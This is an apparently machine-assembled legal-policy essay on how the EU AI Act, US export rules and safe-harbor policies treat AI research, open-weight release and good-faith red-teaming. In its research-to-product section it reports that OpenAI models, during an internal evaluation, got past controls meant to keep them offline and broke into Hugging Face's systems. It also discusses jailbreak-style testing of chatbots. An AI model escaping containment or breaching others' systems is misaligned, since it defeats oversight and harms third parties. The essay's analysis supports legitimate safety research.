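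One objection is that the Act covers general-purpose models only once a provider places them on the market, so it would not cover a model used only internally. Pistillo replies that recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when a lab builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Labs usually have to do this to make a model useful. A coding assistant, for example, needs an interface, tools and access to files. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a lab's weaker, specialised systems but not its most capable models.

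The same recital contains a better argument for the labs, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The recital says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This could exempt a model that summarises staff meetings, but it would be harder to apply to one that writes most of the code for a lab's products.

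This sentence may matter more than the definition of "putting into service". An ordinary coding assistant is not a high-risk system, so bringing it under the Act as a system would add few duties. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models are more demanding. The accompanying code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research, one of the main concerns about internal deployment, as a source of systemic risk.

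A lab could also argue that a model that helps design its successor is doing scientific research, and so falls under the exclusion in Article 2(6). Pistillo answers that the exclusion requires a sole scientific purpose, and that work to make the next product more capable is product-oriented. This is convincing for a model that engineers use every day to improve a commercial system, but less so for one that a separate team built only to test whether AI can form and check hypotheses.

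Finally, a lab could rely on Article 2(8) by describing internal use as testing before release. That description is partly true. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed new kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed, and that OpenAI paused access as a result. But if employees rely on a model to do their jobs, the lab is using it as well as testing it. Even if all internal use were testing, it might be testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not cover.

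Pistillo still calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment. It is also unclear how much of the activity must take place in the EU. A lab that let only its staff in California use a model, and kept the output there, would have a good case that the Act did not yet apply.

### When academics publish a model

Other scholars fear that the Act covers too much research. Machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS encourage authors to publish their code and models, usually on GitHub or Hugging Face. Wernick and Meding argue that uploading a model may count as placing it on the market, because the Act counts free supply. An online demo carries a greater risk, since adding a user interface turns a model into a system. Publication could bring the rest of the project under the Act earlier than the researchers expected.

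The main counter-argument is that placing on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and publishing a paper is not commerce. Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial activity" is a broad term. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, says non-profit organisations can act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. Wernick and Meding also point out that public authorities and individuals can be providers.

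Their reply shows that a university can act commercially, but not that it does so whenever a doctoral student uploads a model. The Blue Guide treats occasional supply by charities and hobbyists as non-commercial, and a single release alongside a paper is closer to that than to business activity. The argument that a release is non-commercial is weaker for a university group that maintains a popular model for years, and weaker still for a company's research division, because the company can expect the release to attract users and customers.

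Many published models would face few duties even if the Act applied, because they are neither high-risk systems nor general-purpose models. Wernick and Meding see more risk in research on subjects such as face recognition, and suggest that even in-house research on banned practices could be illegal. The Act's text does not support that suggestion, because Article 2(6) exempts qualifying systems from the whole regulation, including the bans. The separate exemption for open-source systems, by contrast, expressly leaves the bans in place.

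Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models without an interface, to state that they are sharing them only for scientific research, and to make users agree to that limit. Anyone who used the model for anything else might then take on a provider's duties. Wernick and Meding acknowledge that this would work poorly for general-purpose models and would not protect a company that planned a product. Leaving out the interface could also make research less useful, since a demo lets people without programming skills look for faults.

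They would prefer lawmakers or the Commission to confirm that researchers are free to publish a model with a label saying it does not yet comply with the Act. Companies should not be able to use this route to release commercial systems.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity to exploit gaps between rules. Liane Colonna raised this danger in a 2023 chapter, *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?*, while the Act was still a draft. The concern is that partnerships between universities and companies make it hard to tell when science becomes product development, so a generous exclusion could let commercial developers avoid their duties. Meszaros and colleagues describe how a company might present a model as scientific research and later turn it into a product, avoiding the early costs of compliance.

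In the final Act, a company gains little by calling development scientific, because Article 2(8) already exempts product development. The label is more useful once people are using the system. A company could call its internal coding assistant a research tool, or offer hospitals a "research version" of a diagnostic system that doctors consult when treating patients. Neither system should meet the conditions in Article 2(6), but a regulator would need to know how people actually used it.

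Neither Meszaros and colleagues nor Wernick and Meding report that any company has avoided the Act in this way. Both base their arguments on the Act's text and on hypothetical cases.

Guidance could close some of these gaps. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, the Commission planned to publish practical guidance on high-risk AI during 2026, and stakeholders had also asked for more detail on the research exclusions. The Commission does not appear to have issued guidelines specifically on the exclusions. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models touch on the subject. Pistillo points out that they list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

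The July 2026 amendment does not appear to have changed either exclusion. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Researchers who publish such systems therefore have more time to comply. The rules on general-purpose models already apply, so the exclusions currently matter most to the labs that build those models.

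### From experiment to product

Suppose a lab with engineers in Paris trains a language model to test a new way to teach models to plan. The experiment works, and the lab gives the model to its engineers, who use it to write code for the company's products. Six months later, the lab sells customers access to the model.

These steps correspond closely to the three stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's document requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

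| Step | OpenAI's stage | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists train and test the model | Research | Applies only if the model has no other purpose | Applies |
| Engineers use it to write product code | Internal deployment | Does not apply | Ends, on Pistillo's reading |
| The company sells access | External deployment | Does not apply | Has ended on any reading |

Article 2(8) exempts the lab while its scientists train and test the model, even if the lab already hopes to turn it into a product. Article 2(6) might also apply if the scientists wanted only to answer their research question.

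OpenAI's research stage includes use as well as testing, so it does not exactly match either exclusion. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, mentions OpenAI's example of 10,000 AI agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Although this is scientific work, Article 2(6) would not cover it if OpenAI had developed the model partly for sale. Article 2(8) would cover it only if solving the problem was still a test and not the model's first use for its intended purpose.

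Research can also cause harm before anyone deploys a model. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Article 2(8) would probably exclude such an evaluation from the AI Act even if it took place in Europe, although other laws would still apply. The argument for regulating research lightly depends partly on experiments being controlled, and here the controls failed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection.

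On Pistillo's reading, once the engineers in Paris start using the model for their work, the lab has put an AI system into service, and the model inside it counts as placed on the market. The lab could reply that writing code is a purely internal process, but this code goes into products for customers. If the engineers had used the model only to write code for further experiments, the lab would have a stronger argument that its products did not depend on the model.

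OpenAI also treats internal deployment as a major change. According to 日本時事新聞, a model deployed internally can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether people can monitor it effectively. It then monitors all internal use of its most advanced models.

A dated safety review of this kind could help a regulator establish when a lab put a model into service. It would not be conclusive, because OpenAI separates its stages by the risks and safeguards involved, not by the legal purpose of the work. OpenAI (2026) also wrote, when describing its governance framework, that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could therefore hold a review before internal use without accepting that the Act applied from that date.

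Neither exclusion protects the lab once it sells access. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether a provider must then check a model's compliance back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. The Act does not make the original experiment unlawful, but the provider needs information about how it trained the model. The code of practice also calls for providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including during development before release. A lab that hopes to sell an experimental model therefore has good reason to keep records from the start, since it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

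## Open release as a reason for lighter rules

Instead of selling access to a model, a lab can publish its weights. Scientists usually publish their results, and both EU and American rules are lighter for some kinds of publication. Recital 102 of the AI Act justifies the lighter EU rules on the grounds that openly licensed models can contribute to research and innovation, and that a model is more transparent if its developer publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use.

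Neither reason requires the developer to be a researcher. Companies also release weights to win users, sell related services or weaken rivals.

### Why companies give models away

A company can have both motives at once. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites Zixuan Li, a product director at the Chinese company Z.ai, who said that companies release weights to contribute to research and to gain acceptance abroad. Chinese models have gained users. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models, according to Lawfare.

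Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, wants a share of what others earn from its Kimi K3 model, which it released in July 2026. Most businesses can use and modify K3 for free. But a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) points out that this threshold counts all of a company's revenue, so a large cloud provider could need an agreement before it earns anything from K3. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about taking up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services.

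In the United States, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI offer open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Meta's licence for Llama 4 lets most businesses use the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. In practice, this affects only Meta's largest competitors. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it gives up little by releasing a model, while companies that sell access to their models may lose customers to the free one.

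### The AI Act's open-source exemptions

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption "surprisingly limited" because it does not cover banned systems, high-risk systems or those that interact directly with people. A university that puts an open-source chatbot online must therefore tell users they are talking to a machine, unless one of the Act's research exclusions applies.

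Article 53(2) has a separate exemption for general-purpose models, and Article 54(6) adds to it. Neither applies to models with systemic risk, the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm.

| Provider's duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Inform developers who build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
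| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Does not apply | Applies |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal how the developer tested the model either, yet the exemption removes the duty to document its testing. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, criticises the Act's definition of open source as minimal because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model.

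To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The developer can require credit, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

Under recital 103, the developer also cannot monetise the model. The European Commission (2025) interprets monetisation broadly, and includes:

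- letting academics use the model for free but charging for commercial or large-scale use;
- selling support or maintenance that people need in order to access or run the model;
- offering the model only on the developer's own platform, for a fee or with paid advertising;
- requiring users to provide personal data, unless the developer uses it only for security and gains nothing from it.

A developer can sell support, extensions or a premium version and still qualify for the lighter rules, as long as the open model remains free and usable without them.

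The Chinese company DeepSeek seems to meet these conditions with its V4-Pro model. It sells access to its own hosted copy, but it also releases the weights under the permissive MIT licence, so others are free to profit from the model too. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek raised its peak prices by 350%, but customers who object can run the model elsewhere. Moonshot and Meta also hope to profit from open weights, but their models do not qualify. Moonshot's K3 requires large providers of AI services to sign a separate commercial agreement. Meta's Llama 4 requires extra permission above a certain number of users, and the Commission rules out such licences.

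The Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Research-only licences

The Commission also does not count a release as open if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use. A university that releases a model only for research therefore cannot qualify, even though a company could qualify with an identical model if it let anyone sell products based on it.

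Academics who follow Wernick and Meding's advice to make users agree to use a model only for scientific research therefore lose the open-source exemption if the model is general-purpose. Their university would have to rely on Article 2(6), the exclusion for systems and models made only for science, or argue that publishing a model with a paper is not a commercial activity. The guidelines make the second argument harder because they list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, though they also say that each case needs its own assessment.

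Some developers may have no choice of licence, as when NVIDIA restricted NV-Embed-v2 because of its training data.

The Commission's position makes sense if the aim is to encourage innovation, because a start-up cannot build a product on a model licensed only for research. It is harder to justify as a way to promote transparency, since scientists can examine the weights just as closely under that licence as under one that allows commercial use.

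### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the model's parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A university model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, would take about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. That is above the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model, but only about one sixtieth of the threshold for systemic risk. The university could therefore benefit from the open-source exemption.

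A company with a large research budget has some ways to stay below the systemic risk threshold. It does not have to count the computing used for exploratory experiments if they improve the model only through what its staff learned, or the computing used to train a larger model that then teaches a smaller one, a method called distillation. The company could therefore build a powerful model for its own products, distil it into a smaller open one, and claim the exemption for the smaller model. But it would have to count the computing used to generate private training data for the smaller model, which limits this advantage.

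### Freedom to publish in American export law

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to other countries and to foreign nationals, but they exclude most published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology counts as published if it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, and so is offering it through a subscription that anyone can buy. A publisher can therefore charge for access, which would end the exemption in the EU.

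Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor can still check a paper for confidential information the sponsor supplied, or briefly delay publication to protect patent rights. The IRS took a similar view of sponsored research in 1976.

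A company's results become subject to the regulations if it decides to keep them proprietary. They can qualify as fundamental research again once the company removes the restrictions.

The company's profit motive does not matter. An older version of the rule, *§ 734.8 Information resulting from fundamental research*, had a separate category for corporate research, but the current text, which dates from 2016, does not distinguish between types of institution. Even before that change, under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), it made no difference where scientists worked, though it did matter if an employer or sponsor restricted publication.

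An American model released on the same terms as K3 would probably count as published, because those terms require some companies to pay but don't stop anyone from sharing the weights. A model released under a research-only licence that prohibited sharing would have trouble qualifying for lighter treatment under both the American and the EU rules.

### Open weights and recent export controls

So far, open-weight models have avoided American export restrictions. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not open weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. One company's open release could therefore have freed a competitor's closed model from control. The Trump administration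 announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and has not enforced it.

Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for leaving open weights out: nobody can contain them after publication. This reason applies whether or not the release has any scientific value.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted partners from the order on Mythos 5.

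*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on the exclusion for published software. The argument seems weak to the extent that the order concerned the models themselves, because customers received only answers, not the weights. Anthropic would have had a much stronger case if it had already posted the weights online, even though this would have given foreign users far more than paid access did.

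The Commerce Department could close this gap by changing the rule. Its export controls already cover some published material, including certain encryption software and files that a machine can use to make gun parts. But the First Amendment may limit what the department can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

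### Applying the rules to companies and nonprofits

Suppose a company's research division trains two small general-purpose models. It publishes one under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and keeps the other for the company's products. The EU's open-source exemption covers the published model, even if the company also sells a hosted version. The published model also falls outside US export regulations. The unpublished model gets neither benefit, however scientific the work behind it was.

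Under American law, if managers can block a paper for commercial reasons, the division's unpublished results do not count as fundamental research until the managers give up that power or approve publication. Even without that status, the company would not necessarily need an export licence, because that depends on the technology and where it is being sent.

The rules on open release apply in the same way whether or not a nonprofit controls the developer. ChatGPT's models are not open, despite the OpenAI Foundation's charitable mission, because their weights are secret. OpenAI can still use the EU exemption for a smaller model that it releases under a permissive licence, even though it earns revenue from ChatGPT. Even a nonprofit as open as Ai2 would lose the exemption for a general-purpose model that it restricted to research. These rules are easier to apply than the tests for a research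 organisation or a non-commercial purpose, because a regulator can mostly rely on the licence and the download page.

### The case for lighter rules

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission and run it on their own computers. Hugging Face benefited from this in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The company wanted to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safety restrictions interfered because the analysis involved real attack commands. Uren reports that Hugging Face instead used Z.ai's open GLM 5.2 and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The company also kept its sensitive data on its own hardware.

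Researchers with little money can modify an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The Commission helps them by treating people who modify a model as its provider only if they change it significantly. As a rough guide, a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A university group adapting a large model is unlikely to use that much.

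The largest models are less accessible. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter. Most university groups would have to pay a cloud provider to run it, although they could choose which provider.

### The case against

A developer can restrict access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but this would not delete existing copies. Uren cites research showing that people can quickly remove an open model's safeguards, and a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that put the leading open models only four to seven months behind the most capable closed ones.

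This is a good reason to withhold an exemption from the most capable models, as the AI Act does. American policy has gone the other way. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American companies' open-weight models are exempt from the government's voluntary safety review of advanced models. MacCarthy argues that the review should cover them. The case for including them is strong, because a review before release may be the last chance to prevent an open model's misuse.

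Lighter rules can also favour large companies. A firm that earns money from advertising or cloud services can afford to give a model away under a permissive licence and claim the EU exemption, while a start-up that depends on licence fees cannot, even if its model is equally useful to scientists. The Commission makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, the smallest businesses, but that will not help a start-up that sells to larger customers. This advantage for large firms is modest in the EU, because the exemption mainly saves paperwork and does not cover the most powerful models.

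## Legal protection for good-faith AI safety research

Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so outside researchers have to open an account and accept the company's terms. Testing for dangerous behaviour often breaks those terms, for example when a researcher tries to persuade a chatbot to help build a weapon.

A safe harbor would protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith. In most versions, protection depends on how people test a system and what they do with the findings, so it can cover a company's scientist as well as a professor. The EU's rules on researchers' access to platform data are much stricter about who qualifies.

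### What an outside researcher risks

The most immediate risk for researchers is losing their accounts. In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen got the image generator Midjourney to produce near-copies of film stills, and Midjourney banned Southen, as Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus recounted in IEEE Spectrum. A company can end a study this way without going to court.

Well-connected researchers can often get permission in advance. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, point out that much published work comes from groups with direct links to the companies they assess, while thousands of other researchers may be unwilling to break the terms of service. Longpre added in a talk published by FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that some researchers fear testing a lab will hurt their chances of getting a job there.

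A company could also sue for breach of contract. A researcher who caused no financial loss would probably owe little, but might struggle to pay for a defence.

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue over losses of at least $5,000. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed into part of a system do not break this law merely by using that part for a forbidden purpose. Typing hostile prompts into one's own account is therefore unlikely to be hacking. Opening a new account after a ban or using a flaw to read other people's conversations is riskier. Companies may still call clever prompting hacking. In 2024, OpenAI accused The New York Times of paying someone to hack its products, because the newspaper had prompted ChatGPT to reproduce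 its articles.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A researcher can break this rule without infringing anyone's copyright.

### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily commit to a legal and a technical safe harbor for good-faith, public-interest research that follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. A company would promise not to sue over such research and not to close the researcher's account. Researchers need both commitments because a promise not to sue doesn't help much if they can no longer use the model.

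According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, researchers would also have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* says the protection should cover research on every kind of output the terms of service prohibit, not only research on conventional security flaws.

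Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven leading developers Longpre and colleagues examined offered comprehensive protection. Meta and Anthropic had policies for good-faith researchers, but reserved the right to decide at their "sole discretion" who had acted in good faith. A company has an interest in finding bad faith when a study embarrasses it. Longpre and colleagues considered denying companies this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

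More than 350 researchers and advocates supported the idea in an open letter in March 2024. But several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government forced them to.

Companies have one reason to hesitate: a criminal and a researcher may type the same prompt. If a company kept every self-described researcher's account open, criminals could easily avoid suspension by claiming to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, and giving people a way to appeal a suspension. Vetting would help a doctoral student more than a hobbyist, so protection would again depend partly on the researcher's status, which a good-faith standard avoids.

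Some adversaries would learn of a flaw only when someone published it, and a company may need weeks to fix it. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. Their argument is stronger for research that gives the company time to respond before publication, as the proposal requires.

Lawmakers also use "safe harbor" for bills that protect AI developers. The federal RISE bill, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors rely on their models, if the developers publish technical documentation. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophic harm that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety and transparency reports.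 Neither bill would protect the people who test the models, and both could make companies less eager to hear from testers, since a company would owe less if an undiscovered flaw hurt someone.

### Precedents in security and copyright law

The proposal draws on computer security, where outsiders have been looking for flaws for decades. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Under its definition, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to make that type of system or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify.

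The policy binds only federal prosecutors. Companies can still sue, and states have their own anti-hacking laws. The policy also refers to security flaws, which may not include a chatbot giving racist answers or encouraging self-harm. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other organisations, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

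The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith security research from copyright law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and this research has had one since 2015. The exemption covers devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired, and other people's computers if the owner or operator gives permission. A researcher can therefore use it to examine their own smart speaker, but not a chatbot on a company's servers unless the company agrees.

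In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a new exemption for studying bias and other trustworthiness issues in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported an exemption. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers had not shown that section 1201 was hindering it. Most of the obstacles they described, such as account suspensions, came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed. The Office thought Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

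This reasoning is sound for section 1201, and it shows why the technical safe harbor matters. Klyman and colleagues had acknowledged that a copyright exemption would not be enough, though their concern was that researchers could still face claims under anti-hacking law. Some uncertainty remains because the refusal does not establish that bypassing a model's safeguards is lawful. The current exemptions last until October 2027, so researchers can present better evidence in the next round.

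### Policies adopted since the proposal

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January as a standard text that its customers can adopt. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith research as testing an AI system for a potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must use the findings "primarily" to promote the security or safety of the system or its users.

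HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research covers researchers only if they access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing. Its AI safe harbor omits "solely", so it can more easily cover someone who also wants to write a thesis or attract clients.

A company that adopts the AI version promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also waives any terms of service that would interfere with the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will state on request that the researcher acted in good faith. The legal safe harbor is much clearer than the technical one, because the company does not expressly promise to keep the researcher's account open. It would, however, find it hard to justify a ban for breaking a term it had waived.

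The protection has other gaps:

- It covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A start-up that builds a chatbot on another lab's model cannot authorise anyone to attack that model.
- It covers research that people report to the company. Someone who publishes without reporting first may have no protection.
- The findings must mainly help the system or its users. Southen's tests of Midjourney were mostly useful to artists and film studios, so they might not qualify.

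HackerOne's guidance on who judges good faith is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Under its *Safe Harbor*, a company should not be the sole judge, both sides should look to established practice if they disagree, and the company cannot withdraw protection retroactively. But HackerOne wrote this guidance in terms of security research, where practice is well established. AI researchers have fewer shared standards to appeal to, and the AI statement has no procedure for disputes.

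New HackerOne programmes include the security safe harbor by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but this does not mean that Anthropic has adopted it.

The labs have mostly kept to their own policies. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report vulnerabilities and pays rewards through a bug bounty programme. According to CyberScoop, it also selects people for a network of outside testers and decides which tests of its models to commission from them. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to study safety and misuse.

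Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who test its systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. They may do only what is necessary to prove the flaw exists. Anthropic supports their right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing. The safe harbor that IBM (2025) adopted similarly covers people who access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing.

A strict reading of "sole purpose" would exclude a doctoral student who wanted both to report a flaw and to write a chapter about it. A more sensible reading would treat the chapter as a use of the findings, which a separate condition can regulate. HackerOne's wording avoids the problem.

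The closest thing to an industry-wide commitment is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators for testing the most capable models or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. Companies still have considerable say over which evaluators get access, so the code protects uninvited testers less than those a company has accepted.

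### The status test in the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers studying risks such as disinformation demand internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National regulators vet each applicant, and the detailed rules have applied since October 2025.

To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, as EU copyright law defines it, and be "independent from commercial interests". They must also disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. Article 40 lets researchers collect data that is already publicly accessible without belonging to a research organisation, but they must still be independent from commercial interests.

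Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers an enforceable right, which no company's safe harbor does. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But Article 40 applies to an AI model only if the model is part of a large platform or search engine, and it lets researchers obtain data about a service but doesn't permit them to attack the service.

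The two approaches treat four kinds of tester very differently:

| Tester | Good-faith test | Article 40 (internal data) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator paid by a lab | Can qualify despite the fee | A company fails; a nonprofit institute must show that it is still independent |
| Bounty hunter | Can qualify, but not by withholding findings until someone pays | Fails without a research organisation |
| Rival lab | Can qualify if it does not copy the system to compete | Usually fails both conditions |
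| Lab's own staff | Need only their employer's permission for its models; count as rivals when they test others' | Usually fail both conditions |

A paid evaluator rarely needs a safe harbor for work that its contract authorises. It needs one if it goes beyond the contract, for example by testing the public version of a model after the job has ended. The good-faith test would then treat it like anyone else. Passing this test doesn't show that the evaluator's results are impartial, because it can test carefully, harm nobody, and still write a lenient report in order to be hired again.

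Article 40 handles that problem better because it requires researchers to be independent and to disclose their funding. A university lab with a company partner meets the affiliation requirement, but it may fail the independence requirement if the partner is the platform under study or a competitor.

Article 40's conditions would make little sense for people who report flaws. A bounty hunter's commercial motive is useful because the reward encourages people to report a flaw instead of selling it to criminals. The company can check whether the flaw is real, so it does not have to trust the finder. Platform data, however, may contain private information about millions of people who never agreed to the study, and readers usually cannot repeat the analysis. This justifies stricter rules about who gets the data, although it is less clear why a careful journalist or independent scientist should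 never qualify for the internal data.

### Could a competitor use safety research as cover?

AI companies have good reason to worry about competitors that pose as ordinary users. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which the labs could use to distil those models into their own. The accounts had an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each. A diligent safety tester could easily exceed that, so the number of prompts from one account is weak evidence of bad faith.

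Such a campaign would still fail HackerOne's test, which lists copying an AI system to create a competing product as conduct that may be inconsistent with good faith. To pass, the labs would also have had to report flaws to Anthropic and use what they learned mainly for safety. Anthropic's own policy limits testing to what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and 16 million exchanges exceed that.

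Real safety work is harder to classify when a rival does it. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for those purposes. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had agreed to run on each other's models.

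Suppose a lab without such an agreement studies how a competitor's model resists manipulation, reports the weaknesses it finds and publishes a paper. It then uses transcripts from the study to train its own model to refuse dangerous requests. The public gains from the report and the safer model, but the lab has also improved a product it sells. Under HackerOne's definition, the lab's protection would depend on whether safety was the primary use of the findings and whether training on the transcripts amounted to duplicating the competitor's system. Both are hard to judge from outside the lab.

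A rule about how data is used would be easier to enforce than one about motives. A rival that tests a company's model could keep the transcripts away from the teams that train its own products, record who used them, and delete them after publication. If it refused, the company would have good reason to doubt that the research was in good faith.

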